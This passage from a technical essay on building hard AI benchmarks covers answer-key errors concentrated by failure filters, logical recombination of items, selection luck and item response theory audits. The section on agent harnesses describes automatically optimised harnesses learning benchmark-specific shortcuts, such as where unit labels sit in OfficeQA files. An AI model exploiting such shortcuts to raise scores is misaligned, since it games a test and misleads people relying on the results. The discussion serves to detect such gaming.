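The two leading models also translated the items. If the expert missed an ambiguous sentence, the answer key would reflect these models' reading of it. That might have helped them on Base, where they lead the third model by at least 16 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol has no such lead on Hard when models can write code.

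### LogiHard, worked through

LogiHard, the method in Liu, Weng and colleagues' *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (2026), skips the translation. It takes a four-option question with a known answer and relabels the options as statements I to IV, counting the correct one as true and the other three as false. A program then combines the statements with "or", "not" and "only", works out which combinations are true, and offers a mixture of true and false ones as the new options. The model has to select all the true ones.

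In one item, either Zhang or Yan will win a post. If Zhang wins, an overseas project will suffer, and if Yan wins, the company will pause a domestic one. The statements are, in substance:

- I: The overseas project may be unharmed, and the domestic one will not be paused.
- II: If the overseas project suffers, Zhang won.
- III: The overseas project will suffer or the domestic one will be paused.
- IV: If both happen, both men won.

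Only III follows, since one of the men must win and either result affects a project. The program marks III true and the rest false, which determines whether each new option is correct.

| New option | Value |
|---|---|
| A. I or II | False |
| B. Not IV | True |
| C. Only II | False |
| D. Not II | True |
| E. None of the statements | False |

The new key is B and D. Anyone who knows that III is the answer can find it without thinking about the projects again. Liu and colleagues describe the method as resistant to memorisation, but a model that has memorised which statement was correct can work out the new key. Their calculation assumes that the model has no information about how the new options relate to the old ones, yet the item includes both the statements and the combinations.

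A more serious problem is that the word "not" is ambiguous. Statement II does not follow from the premises, because something else could harm the overseas project. But its negation, that the project suffers and Zhang did not win, does not follow either. Option D is correct only if "not II" means "II is not a valid conclusion". Claude Opus 4.6 read it that way and got the item right. The proof that LogiHard preserves validity establishes that the key agrees with the values the program assigned, but not that those values fit an ordinary reading of the text.

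Another item asks which statement best challenges a scholar's claim that smoking and drinking may not shorten life. The original answer was II, that the abstainers in the scholar's comparison also had a very unhealthy diet. Statement III, that smoking and drinking are major causes of deadly cancers, also challenges the claim, but the program marks it false because it was not the best answer. Claude judged that III was a challenge and rejected the option "not III and not IV", which is correct according to the key. Liu and colleagues agree with Claude about III, yet present Claude's answer as a failure to combine statements. The method turned a question about the best answer into one about truth, so the original key is no longer valid.

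### How much of the fall is arithmetic?

Twelve models scored 52% to 74% on the original hard questions and 5% to 38% on the transformed versions. Liu and colleagues report drops of 31% to 56%, but their detailed scores show drops of 26 to 56 percentage points, averaging 37. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 89.84% to 42.86%.

The before and after scores come from different sets of questions. Of LogiHard's 2,000 questions, 539 are transformed, and an adaptive test picked each model's next question based on that model's earlier answers. The MMLU test started with 128 questions, but no whole number of correct answers out of 128 gives 42.86%, so the second score must come from a different number of questions.

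The scoring rule also matters, because a model apparently must select exactly the right set of options. The paper does not state this outright, but in the smoking item Claude chose three of the four correct options and no wrong ones, and this counted as a failure. If a model has to judge four statements and gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all four right only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time.

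The original format is easier because a model can rely on exactly one option being correct. A wrong choice misjudges two statements, the one chosen and the correct one, but gets the other two right. An original accuracy of a therefore corresponds to a per-statement accuracy of 1 − (1 − a)/2, which for MMLU is almost exactly 95%. A model must also interpret the new options correctly, and a typical item has six of them. For illustration, the table assumes that it interprets each one correctly 95% of the time.

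| Accuracy (%) | Original format | Per statement | All four statements | Also all six options | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiHard, average of 12 models | 62.5 | 81.3 | 44 | 32 | 25.2 |
| MMLU | 89.8 | 94.9 | 81 | 60 | 42.9 |
| Human volunteers | 84.0 | 92.0 | 72 | 53 | 79.5 |

Having to judge all four statements could explain about 19 of the 37 points lost on LogiHard, but only 9 of the 47 lost on MMLU. If models also make occasional errors on the new options, it could explain about 30 points in each case. These estimates are probably too high if errors cluster as they did in HyperLogic.

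The human scores are the best evidence that the format does not have to lower scores much. Thirty graduate-level volunteers answered the same 30 questions in both forms, without a time limit, and their scores fell by only 4.5 points. But if they saw the original form first, they knew that exactly one statement was correct, which the models did not know. The comparison would be fairer if different people had answered each version.

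Liu and colleagues blame the low scores on models stopping too early. By their count, 58.3% of responses to transformed questions ended after the model had found one or two correct options, even though its reasoning had recognised others. In one puzzle, Claude worked out the right day, noted that options D and E were true, and then selected only B. This is a failure to follow the instructions, but it can't be the whole explanation. Models scored only 31.2% on items with one correct option, where stopping early does no harm, and 12.4% on items with several. If they did as well on the second group as on the first, the average would rise only from about 25% to 31%.

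Of the 408 failures the researchers classified, 21.1% involved misjudged statements and 89.9% involved errors in combining statements, with some counted under both. This suggests that most errors came after the model had judged the four statements, so the arithmetic would explain less. But the smoking item belongs to the second group, so some of these errors may be disagreements with the answer key.

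The drops in accuracy therefore can't be attributed specifically to a weakness in combining logical statements. A cleaner test would use the same questions in both forms and measure accuracy on each new option as well as on whole items. The prompt could also identify the true statement. If the model still chose the wrong options, the failure would be in combining the statements.

### When complex inputs are easier

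A question may have more than one reasonable answer even when a program computes the answer key. In Ma, Ma and colleagues' *A2RBench* (2026), a model sees examples of inputs and outputs, infers the rule that connects them, and applies it to a new input. A language model writes each rule as a Python function f and writes a second function g that should undo it. A program checks that g(f(x)) = x for the chosen inputs and runs f to get the answers.

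The check catches many programming errors, and Ma and colleagues prove that a rule that passes it for every possible input gives each input a unique answer. But the check cannot show that no other rule fits the examples. Suppose the examples turn [1, 2] into [2, 4] and [3, 4] into [6, 8]. Doubling turns [5, 6] into [10, 12], but the rule 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) fits the same examples and gives [34, 132]. Both rules can be undone on these inputs. People prefer doubling because it is simpler, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, but for less familiar rules the simplest rule may not be obvious.

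They also made up to nine variations of each task by keeping the rule and changing the inputs. Models solved the variation with the highest measured input complexity 54.8% of the time, nearly three times the baseline. They attribute this to structured inputs leaving fewer plausible rules. However, they measured complexity with a compression ratio, and a ratio of 4.29 would normally mean that the inputs shrink to less than a quarter of their size. Such inputs are repetitive rather than complex, so the models' success on them may be less surprising.

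Tasks on three-dimensional arrays were likewise easier than tasks on two-dimensional grids. The models that wrote the tasks used simpler rules in three dimensions, with fewer nested conditions. Longer inputs or extra dimensions therefore don't reliably make tasks harder, even when every answer is computed correctly.

### Shortcuts in file layouts and tool outputs

For AI agents, an item includes more than a question, because the agent may have to search files, run commands and read the results. It does so through a harness, which consists of the prompts, memory and code that control how the model uses its tools. Developers now use other models to improve harnesses automatically, with the benchmark score as feedback, and this can build a shortcut into the harness.

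*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. In OfficeQA's text files, 95.2% of the statements of units, such as "in millions of dollars", come immediately before a table. A harness could learn to look for units only there, and new questions would not reveal the habit because they use the same files. Keeping track of units is part of the task, but relying on their position in this release is a shortcut.

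Their method, CHASE, pits two models against each other. A proposer edits the harness to raise its score. A challenger then looks for a change in presentation, such as a different format for search results, that leaves the tasks intact but removes the improvement. If R is the average score, H₀ the original harness and H the edited one, the gain under presentation b is

G_b = R_b(H) − R_b(H₀)

and the gain loss is

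Δ_b = G_released − G_b.

Comparing gains matters because a new format may make the tasks harder for any harness. If both harnesses lose ten points, the gain loss is zero because the difference between their scores hasn't changed.

Each change must pass seven automatic checks before any agent runs on it:

- The question and its correct answer stay the same.
- The documents keep their content, with nothing added, removed or moved between them.
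- The agent has the same tools and the same limits on their use.
- The scorer gives the same verdicts on fixed right and wrong answers.
- Only the declared parts of the presentation change.
- The change does not depend on particular questions or answers.
- Running it again gives the same result, and reversible changes can be undone.

Unlike HARDEN's model-based checks, these methods do not use a language model to judge whether a rewrite looks faithful, but someone still has to decide what may change. For example, relying on the order of a tool's output fields is legitimate if the tool's documentation guarantees that order.

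When a change passes, CHASE tests it on fresh tasks. If the change removes enough of the harness's gain, CHASE adds it to an archive, and later harnesses must keep their gain under every archived change.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix software problems and hidden tests check the result. The archived change put tags around the problem description and reversed the order of the fields in tool outputs. The reference solutions still passed all the tests. The table compares CHASE with HarnessEvolve, which also improves harnesses automatically but does not vary the presentation. Each harness made five attempts at each of 21 tasks, or 105 runs per presentation.

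| | Gain as released (points) | Gain after the change (points) | Gain loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessEvolve | 8.57 (9 runs) | 3.81 (4 runs) | 4.76 |
| CHASE | 11.43 (12 runs) | 10.48 (11 runs) | 0.95 |

The contrast is based on a few runs, and the confidence intervals for the score differences between the two methods include zero. CHASE had also selected its harness using the same change, so the result does not show that the harness would withstand a new change. The search was also noisy. The change increased an earlier harness's gain by 16 points on one set of ten tasks and reduced it by 16 points on another set of ten.

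Syn-Ledger, a synthetic benchmark, gives stronger evidence. Zhu and colleagues planted its shortcuts themselves, so they could remove them and measure performance without them on 208 tasks. HarnessEvolve's score fell from 93.6% to 18.3%, and CHASE's fell from 87.2% to 38.3%. CHASE's 20-point lead without the shortcuts is too large to be chance.

But the original harness's score also fell, from 81.9% to 15.2%. Most of the dependence on the planted shortcuts therefore existed before anyone optimised the harness, and the gain-loss formula cancels it out. The formula is suited to judging an improvement to an agent, but a benchmark's makers also need the plain scores before and after the change to judge the benchmark.

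## Checking whether hard items simply have wrong answers

When an item's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so a filter that selects the items models fail will keep it as a hard item. Adaptive generation has the same weakness. The proportion of items with wrong answer keys in a benchmark built either way can be surprisingly high.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a share p of the keys in a pool of N items is wrong. If a share c of those items survives the filter, pcN of them remain. If a share f of all items survives, fN items remain in total. The key error rate among the survivors is therefore

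pcN / fN = pc/f

The rate rises whenever wrongly keyed items survive more often than the average item (c > f). If s is the share of sound items that survives, then f = pc + (1 − p)s.

Suppose 5% of the items in a pool of 10,000 have wrong answer keys, and an adversary model fails 95% of those items. The table shows what remains if the model fails 10% of the correctly keyed items, and if it fails only 2%.

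| | Before filtering | Adversary fails 10% of sound items | Adversary fails 2% of sound items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound items | 9,500 | 950 | 190 |
| Wrongly keyed items | 500 | 475 | 475 |
| Key error rate | 5% | 33% | 71% |

A better adversary model raises the key error rate because it solves more of the sound items, so fewer of them survive the filter. The filter creates no errors, and the same 475 bad items survive in both cases. A model that guessed at random among four options would fail 75% of both the sound and the bad items, leaving the key error rate at 5%.

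Requiring several models to fail also raises the share of items with wrong keys. A filter multiplies the odds that a key is wrong by c/s, where c is the share of wrongly keyed items it keeps and s is the share of sound items it keeps. With the weaker adversary, this turns odds of 1 to 19 into 1 to 2. If a second model failed the same shares of items independently of the first, the odds would become 4.75 to 1, or 83% wrong. Real models tend to fail the same sound items, so a second model would raise the odds by less. AFLite has a similar problem, because it keeps items with low predictability scores, and an item whose key contradicts the classifiers gets a low score.

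The 95% in this example is an assumption, and the actual figure depends on the kind of item. A model will rarely match a wrong numerical answer key by accident. But if the key repeats a common mistake, a model may have learned the same mistake, and the filter will then remove the item.

### Failure filters on ImageNet

Measuring the effect requires a benchmark whose wrong answers have already been identified. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses the validation set of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Each of the set's 50,000 photographs is labelled with one of 1,000 classes, and the label serves as the answer key. Annotators have relabelled the whole set twice. For ReImageNet, they drew a box around every noticeable object, and a label counts as wrong if its class is not among the boxed objects. For ReaL, they accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. The share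 of original labels that are wrong is 11.1% under ReImageNet and 15.7% under ReaL. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images. The figures below use ReImageNet unless otherwise stated.

Guo ran 103 image classifiers on the set and counted the wrong labels among the images that different filters would keep. Two of the filters copy those used by published benchmarks. ImageNet-D kept images that four models misclassified, and ImageNet-Hard kept images that the model CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops.

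| Rule for keeping an image | Images kept (%) | Wrong labels among them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 11.1 |
| One standard classifier (ResNet-50) fails | about 25 | 28 |
| Four models fail (ImageNet-D's rule) | 10.8 | 41.4 |
| CLIP fails on all 324 crops (ImageNet-Hard's rule) | 3.3 | 53.6 |
| All 66 supervised classifiers fail | 3.8 | 61 |

The 66 classifiers in the last row all learned from ImageNet's labels. All of them were marked wrong on the same 1,892 images, and the relabelling gave a clear result for 1,833 of these. The label was wrong for 61% (69% by ReaL). Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a model could name something in the picture and still be marked wrong. Only 11% were the kind of image that a maker of a hard benchmark wants, a correctly labelled picture of a single object that none of the models could name.

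A strict failure filter is much the same as a tool for finding label errors. Guo ranked the images by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave the label, a common way to look for mistakes, and took as many from the bottom of the list as the filter had kept. Of these, 58% had wrong labels and 77% were images the filter had also kept. People who harden benchmarks publish such images, which people who clean datasets would send for relabelling.

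Guo's figures also show that 95% is too high a value of c for this kind of data. A typical classifier failed about 53% of the wrongly labelled images. About 21% of these images were failed by all 66 classifiers, compared with 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. On the other wrongly labelled images, at least one classifier gave the wrong label, probably because it had learned from training labels with similar errors. The error rate in the answer key still rose steeply, because a wrongly labelled image was about 13 times as likely to survive filtering as a correctly labelled one.

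Across 462 filters, the share of wrong labels among the images kept was roughly 1.3 × p × f^(−0.47), where p is the share of wrong labels in the original pool and f is the share of images kept. Halving f raises this error rate by a factor of about 1.4. If 5% of the pool's labels are wrong and the filter keeps 14% of the images, the formula gives an error rate of about 16%, half the figure in the first worked example.

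The curve is a reasonable first guess, but it was much less accurate on other images. Slightly more detailed versions, with a separate curve for each type of filter, predicted the results for two other families of models on ImageNet with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set collected in the same way as ImageNet, they predicted that 46% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong would have wrong labels, but the true figure was 67%. Their estimates were also too low on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Only 0.8% of its labels are wrong, but the best classifiers almost never miss a correctly labelled image, so few correctly labelled images pass a strict filter. The strictest filters built from these classifiers kept between 13 and 36 images, and about half of those had wrong labels.

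### Where wrong keys did not pile up or hardly mattered

Some benchmarks have avoided the problem of wrong labels. To build ImageNet-A, researchers kept photographs from 200 ImageNet classes that ResNet-50 models misclassified, and then had people select clear pictures of a single object. Guo had one annotator judge 200 of the published images without seeing any model's output. Of the 140 that the annotator could decide, 10% had a wrong label (95% interval 5–16%), no more than in ImageNet itself. The other 60 were unclear, so the error rate across all 200 would be 7% if all 60 labels were right and 37% if all were wrong.

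The filter alone would probably not have produced such a clean set. When Guo ran a similar filter on ImageNet's own pictures of those 200 classes, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%, far below the 60.4% that the curve predicted. The increase was smaller than predicted because the model could choose among only 200 classes, so it matched the label more often, whether the label was right or wrong. The filter therefore kept fewer images but was no better at picking out errors. Human selection may have removed many of the remaining errors, but this comparison can't prove it because the published photographs came from a different source.

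AdVQA is a set of questions about images that people wrote to fool a model. Guo expected it to have more doubtful official answers than VQA v2, an ordinary benchmark of the same kind with ten human answers per question. An official answer counted as disputed if fewer than half of the ten annotators had given it. But only 10.5% of answers in AdVQA were disputed, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2. Within VQA v2, the share of disputed answers was higher among the questions that models failed. It was typically 44% for questions that one model failed, and 66% for those that all six models failed. A plausible explanation for AdVQA's lower rate is that questions annotators judged invalid had been removed, though Guo offered this only after seeing the result.

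A human check doesn't always work this well. ImageNet-Hard removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. About half of the benchmark comes from ImageNet's validation set, so Guo could look up those images in ReImageNet. Of the 5,464 with a clear verdict, 32% had no correct label among the benchmark's accepted answers.

Yet correcting the labels made almost no difference to the best model's score. Guo rescored the images that contain at least one ImageNet class, accepting only the classes that the annotators had found. The best model's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3% (interval for the change: −0.2 to 2.2 points), and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. The best model gained credit for 26% of its former errors and lost credit for 13% of its former successes, because the original label it had matched named something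 not in the picture. These changes affected about 18% of the images but nearly cancelled out. This suggests that the original labels are good enough for ranking models, but less reliable for studying the individual images that a model fails.

When Guo used a more lenient correction, adding the newly found classes to the accepted answers but keeping the old labels, the best model gained 8.0 points. This overstates the improvement, because a model still gets credit for matching a wrong label. Anyone who reports a corrected score should therefore say whether the old labels still count.

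Some images also remain hard after thorough label checks. At least 50 of the 66 classifiers misclassified each of 5,735 ImageNet images, and 36 held-out models scored 22% on these. According to both relabellings, 444 of the images showed only the labelled class. The held-out models' score rose to 44% on those, which is still low enough for the images to count as hard.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many academic fields. A submitted question went on to human review only if frontier models had failed it (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Reviewers did not have to fully verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes. Few expert-level answers can be verified that quickly, so the review could not reliably catch wrong answer keys that had passed the model filter.

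A small share of wrong answer keys among the submissions could have become a much larger share after filtering. If a filter keeps 95% of items with wrong keys and 10% of sound items, a pool with 2.3% wrong keys ends up with 18%. HLE's real figures can't be calculated this way because these rates are unknown for HLE, but the example shows that a high key error rate does not have to mean the question writers were careless.

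FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors when it ran its system on HLE's chemistry and biology questions. It used human reviewers and AI analysis to estimate that about 29% of the answers conflicted with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions. In response, HLE's makers reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answer keys. They estimated that rate at 15.4% for the whole public benchmark.

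*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) is the most extensive audit so far. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, and several AI models tried each question eight times. In-house experts then weighed the evidence and approved 668 items unchanged. For flawed items that looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 stayed "uncertain", often because the field has no agreed way to settle the answer or because the auditors lacked the expertise.

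More than 668 of HLE's questions (27%) have correct keys, because some of the 1,143 revised items had a fault only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. A better estimate comes from the scores that Zhai and colleagues report for text-only questions. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on the items whose question or answer had changed, but only 9.95 points on the full set. If its score on the other items stayed the same, the changed items make up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of the total. The same calculation gives almost exactly the same figure for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

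| Estimate | Items checked | What counted as a fault | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | The answer conflicts with published research | 29 |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree with the key, one reviewer per item | 25 |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | The same, several reviewers per item | 18 |
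| Phan and colleagues | Public benchmark, all fields | Experts disagree with the key | 15.4 |
| Zhai and colleagues (calculated from their scores) | Text-only, all fields | The question or answer needed a change | about 26 |

The number of reviewers explains much of the gap between 29% and 18%. When the makers used a single reviewer, their figure rose to 25%, because any mistake by that reviewer then counts as an error in the key. If a reviewer caught every real fault but also wrongly rejected 8.5% of the sound items, a true rate of 18% would appear as 25%. The criteria also differ. One conflicting article doesn't prove a key wrong in a field where published results often disagree. The 26% includes questions with faulty notation, some of which a model could still have understood.

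One of the revised items shows how hard it can be to tell whether an answer key is wrong. It concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that the main model then accepts or rejects. The question asked what fraction of the proposals the main model would accept if both models were the same. The original key was "less than 1", on the grounds that graphics processors do the two calculations slightly differently, which introduces tiny numerical differences. The revised key is exactly 1, as the theory predicts. The original author may have been right about real hardware, so arguably the question was ambiguous rather than the answer false. Either way, a model that knew the theory would have been marked wrong under the original key.

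After the corrections, models did better on the revised items than on the others. GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52% on the revised items, while its score on the unchanged items works out at about 40%. Grok 4.1 went from 8% to 43%, compared with about 24% on the unchanged items. We would expect this pattern if wrong answer keys had let fairly easy questions through the filter. But the auditors had used models' answers to find suspicious items and suggest repairs, so some of the new keys may favour answers that models tend to give. The unchanged items also include many of the uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong keys. On the full text-only set, the seven models gained 8 to 12 points and their ranking stayed the same.

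The makers have since started HLE-Rolling, which they update over time, and HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of an independent testing firm, now lists HLE-Diamond in its main index and the original HLE among its legacy evaluations. Old and new scores are not comparable, because more accurate answer keys and a different selection of questions can raise a model's score even if the model has not improved.

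### Answering the items again without the key

As with adaptive generation, the most direct check is to have experts answer the items before they see the answer key. Guo's annotator instead saw each image together with its label. To measure how reliable the annotator's judgments were, Guo mixed in 30 images whose correct labels both relabellings agreed on. The annotator decided on 29 of them and never rejected a correct label, but accepted 4 of the 14 wrong ones.

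Including items with known answers also makes it possible to correct the estimate. If reviewers reject a share w of the correct keys and miss a share m of the wrong ones, then

true key error rate = (observed rate − w) / (1 − w − m)

In the half of ImageNet-Hard that does not come from ImageNet, the annotator judged 41% of the labels wrong. With w = 0 and m = 4/14, the corrected figure is 57%. The interval is wide, from 40% to 90%, because 14 wrong labels are too few to estimate m precisely.

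When a reviewer disagrees with the answer key, the item needs investigating, but the key isn't necessarily wrong. The HLE figures show how much a second opinion matters, and a question's writer may have a good reason for the answer that the reviewer missed. It also helps to have reviewers check some items the filter rejected, mixed in with the survivors so that they can't tell them apart. If the answer key is wrong much more often among the survivors, the filter has been selecting for errors. Without this comparison, a 10% error rate among the survivors could just as well be the rate in the original pool.

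Language models can do part of this checking, but relying on them alone is risky. Guo counted a label as wrong if both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected it. On ImageNet images that had survived failure filters, this method found 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of the labels it flagged were wrong. On ImageNet-A, it found only one of the 14 wrong labels that the human annotator had identified. The models' accuracy on one set of images is therefore weak evidence of their accuracy on another.

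### Finding suspicious keys in model answers

When many models have been tested on a benchmark, their answers can show which answer keys to check first. Stronger models usually get a hard but sound item right more often than weaker ones. If the item's answer key is wrong, stronger models can score lower than weaker ones, because they are more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this idea into a test. Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test taker and the properties of each item together. In the version they used, a model with ability t matches the key with probability

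P = g + (u − g) / (1 + e^(−a(t − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the probability changes with ability. The floor g is the probability for a very weak model, and the ceiling u is the probability for an arbitrarily strong one. For a sound item, u should be close to 1.

They first estimated each model's ability from items that behaved normally. Then they fitted the curve to every item twice, with the ceiling fixed at 1 and then at 0, and compared how well the two curves explained the answers. If the curve with a ceiling of 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the answer key, so the key may be wrong.

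The data came from 114 models and about 21,000 items in seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong key. Of the 874 items the test flagged, 81% had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag. One flagged item is about business etiquette in Japan, and the answer marked as better states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the key is much simpler and did nearly as well, with wrong keys in 91.5% of the top 200.

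These percentages are probably somewhat too high. The verdicts on which keys were wrong came from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models. If strong models share a misconception, they will all reject a correct key, and the test and the verdict will both be wrong in the same way.

The test is also harder to apply to hardened benchmarks because it needs some variation between models. Land and Bikel excluded the 8% of items on which all the generative models gave the same answer. Most of those were easy, but some were items that every model got wrong, which a strict failure filter keeps. Even when the answers vary, a low ceiling can mean that the question is beyond all current models. The audit works best with models that cover a wide range of ability and were not used in the filtering. It should be used to decide which items people check first, not which items to delete.

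Wrong keys can also help detect whether a model has been fitted too closely to a benchmark. In the study, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model, which scores other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the keys that the audit had identified as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. Its training data may have included the benchmark's answers, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks.

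Land and Bikel checked the wrong answer keys by hand and traced them to three sources. Many came from mechanical rules, such as marking an answer as better because it met a formatting requirement. Others were errors carried over unnoticed from older datasets. The rest came from questions with no single best answer, so correcting the key would not help.

### Three kinds of falsely hard item

An item can also look hard when its key is correct. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, combined 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks of questions about images, and distinguish three kinds of falsely hard item:

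- **Key errors.** The official answer is wrong.
- **Ambiguous items.** The question lacks information or has more than one reasonable answer.
- **Scoring problems.** The model's answer is right, but the scoring program does not recognise it, for instance because it is rounded differently or uses a synonym.

Each kind shows up differently in the models' answers. If most answers agree with one another but not with the answer key, the key may be wrong. If they split evenly between two options, the question may be ambiguous. If the program can't extract an answer from more than half of the responses, the scoring needs checking. Yuan and colleagues also flagged every item that all 12 of their models failed.

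These rules flagged 5,477 of the 8,831 items that remained after the removal of easy questions and questions that models could answer without the image. Five models from different companies then judged each flagged item, were given one another's verdicts, and judged it again. If at least three of them still found a fault, a human expert made the final decision. This process removed 1,569 items, or 18% of the 8,831.

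Failure by every model was a weaker sign of a defective item here than on ImageNet. Manual checking found defects in 27.8% of the 695 items in the original pool that all 12 models failed, so most appeared to be sound. ZeroBench includes only questions that all frontier models failed, yet 96% of its items passed every stage of MMGist's selection.

That is evidence against assuming that such benchmarks are mostly noise, but human experts saw only the items in which the models had found a fault. Models that can't read an image well enough to answer the question may also be unable to tell that the answer key is wrong. The judges also saw the key and the other models' answers, and in the second round they could follow the majority. Having people check a random sample of the items the judges approved would show how many faults the judges missed.

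MMGist dropped all three kinds of item, which is safe when thousands are left. In a small benchmark of expensive expert questions, this would be wasteful, since key errors and scoring problems can be fixed by just correcting the key or improving the scoring program. An ambiguous item is harder to save because adding the missing information may also make the question easier, so models have to answer the new version before anyone can call it hard.

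## Testing whether the difficulty is repeatable and separates stronger from weaker models

Even if an item's answer key is correct and unambiguous, a model can score low on it by chance when the benchmark's makers test it. A repeatable low score is still of little use if strong and weak models fail the item equally often. The makers can check for both problems using the scores alone.

### Choosing the lowest of many scores

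A language model often gives different answers when it gets the same question several times. Suppose a maker has 44 versions of an item, the number that HARDEN's search generates, and the model truly solves every one of them 80% of the time. No version is harder than any other. If the maker samples ten answers to each, the chance that a given version scores 5 or lower is

P(X ≤ 5) = Σₖ₌₀⁵ C(10, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.033

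and the chance that at least one of the 44 does so is 1 − (1 − 0.033)⁴⁴, or about 77%. On average, the lowest of the 44 scores is 49%. A maker who keeps the lowest-scoring version would therefore report a drop of about 31 points without having made anything harder. The effect is smaller for a more reliable model, but it doesn't go away. If the true accuracy is 95%, the lowest score still averages 76%.

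If the maker now asks for ten new answers to the chosen version, its score will on average go back to 80%. This is regression to the mean. A result picked for being extreme is usually extreme partly because of luck, and that luck does not carry over to a new measurement.

The remedy is to use one set of responses to choose the version and a fresh set to report its score. Ten fresh responses give only a rough estimate for a single item, with a standard error of about 13 points at a true accuracy of 80%. Averaged over 200 such items, the error from sampling responses falls to about 0.9 points. A maker can also measure the effect of luck directly by running the same search on 44 identical copies of the original item, where any drop in score is due to selection alone.

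### How much of HARDEN's drop could be luck?

Kumaran and colleagues report accuracy from ten responses per item and don't describe a second round of sampling, so the published scores are probably the same ones that the search selected for being low. Their error bars don't account for this selection, because they were calculated by resampling the items while keeping the responses fixed. The comparison with simpler rewriting is also uneven, because that method didn't select variants by score. When variants tie, the search picks the one with more varied answers, and the paper then reports the greater variety as a second sign of difficulty.

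The table gives a rough estimate of how much this could matter. It covers only the items for which the search found a lower-scoring variant. The last column assumes that all 44 variants passed the checks and that the model's true accuracy on each stayed at the original average.

| Benchmark and Qwen3.5 model | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy on selected variants (%) | Drop (points) | Drop that luck alone could produce (points) |
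|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, largest model | 94.5 | 30.7 | 64 | 20 |
| FinQA, middle model | 93.4 | 68.1 | 25 | 21 |
| ContractNLI, middle model | 79.2 | 49.1 | 30 | 31 |

Luck cannot explain the drop on PubMedQA, although broken variants could. Luck could explain the whole drop on ContractNLI and most of it on FinQA. It probably contributed less than that, because the checks discarded some variants and luck cannot affect the score on an item that the model always answers the same way. Rescoring 200 items with fresh responses would show how much of the drop is due to luck. This would take 2,000 responses, compared with up to 88,000 for the search.

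New responses from the model used to choose the variants show only that a variant is reliably hard for that model. Testing held-out models shows whether it is hard for others too, and chance in the selection doesn't bias their scores because their responses weren't used to choose the variants. Kumaran and colleagues list this test as future work.

Loops that rely on a single answer are more affected by chance. In ATAD, one wrong answer from the student model is enough to add an item to the benchmark. A student that solves each version 90% of the time has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of failing at least one of four versions.

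### Discrimination

Once the scores are repeatable, the next check is discrimination, or whether each item separates stronger models from weaker ones. The simplest measure is the item-total correlation, which correlates each model's result on the item (1 if right, 0 if wrong) with its score on the rest of the benchmark. Suppose six models score 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% on the other items. If only the top three solve the item, the correlation is 0.88. If only the bottom three solve it, the correlation is −0.88, which is a good reason to check the answer key. If the models at 40, 60 and 90% solve it, the correlation is −0.10, and the item does almost nothing to distinguish better models from worse ones.

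The measure is reliable only with many models. With 12, an item that doesn't separate stronger from weaker models will still show a correlation above 0.3 or below −0.3 about a third of the time. The rest of the benchmark must also be sound. If hardening has damaged most of the items, the total score is a poor standard, and it is safer to use the models' scores on the original items or on another test of the same ability.

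Item response theory separates discrimination from difficulty. The two-parameter model is the curve from Land and Bikel's audit with the floor fixed at 0 and the ceiling at 1:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(t − b)))

Here t is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. On an item with b = 0 and a = 2, a strong model at t = 1 has an 88% chance and a weak one at t = −1 has a 12% chance. With a = 0.5, their chances are 62% and 38%, so it would take many more such items to tell the two models apart.

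The information an item gives about a model of ability t is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when P is 50%. A well-made item can therefore be useless for the models being tested. With a = 1 and b = 4, for example, the strong model succeeds 4.7% of the time and the weak one 0.7%. Such an item may become informative when better models arrive, but an item whose a is near zero will not, because its curve is nearly flat at every ability.

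### How wrong keys compress the gaps

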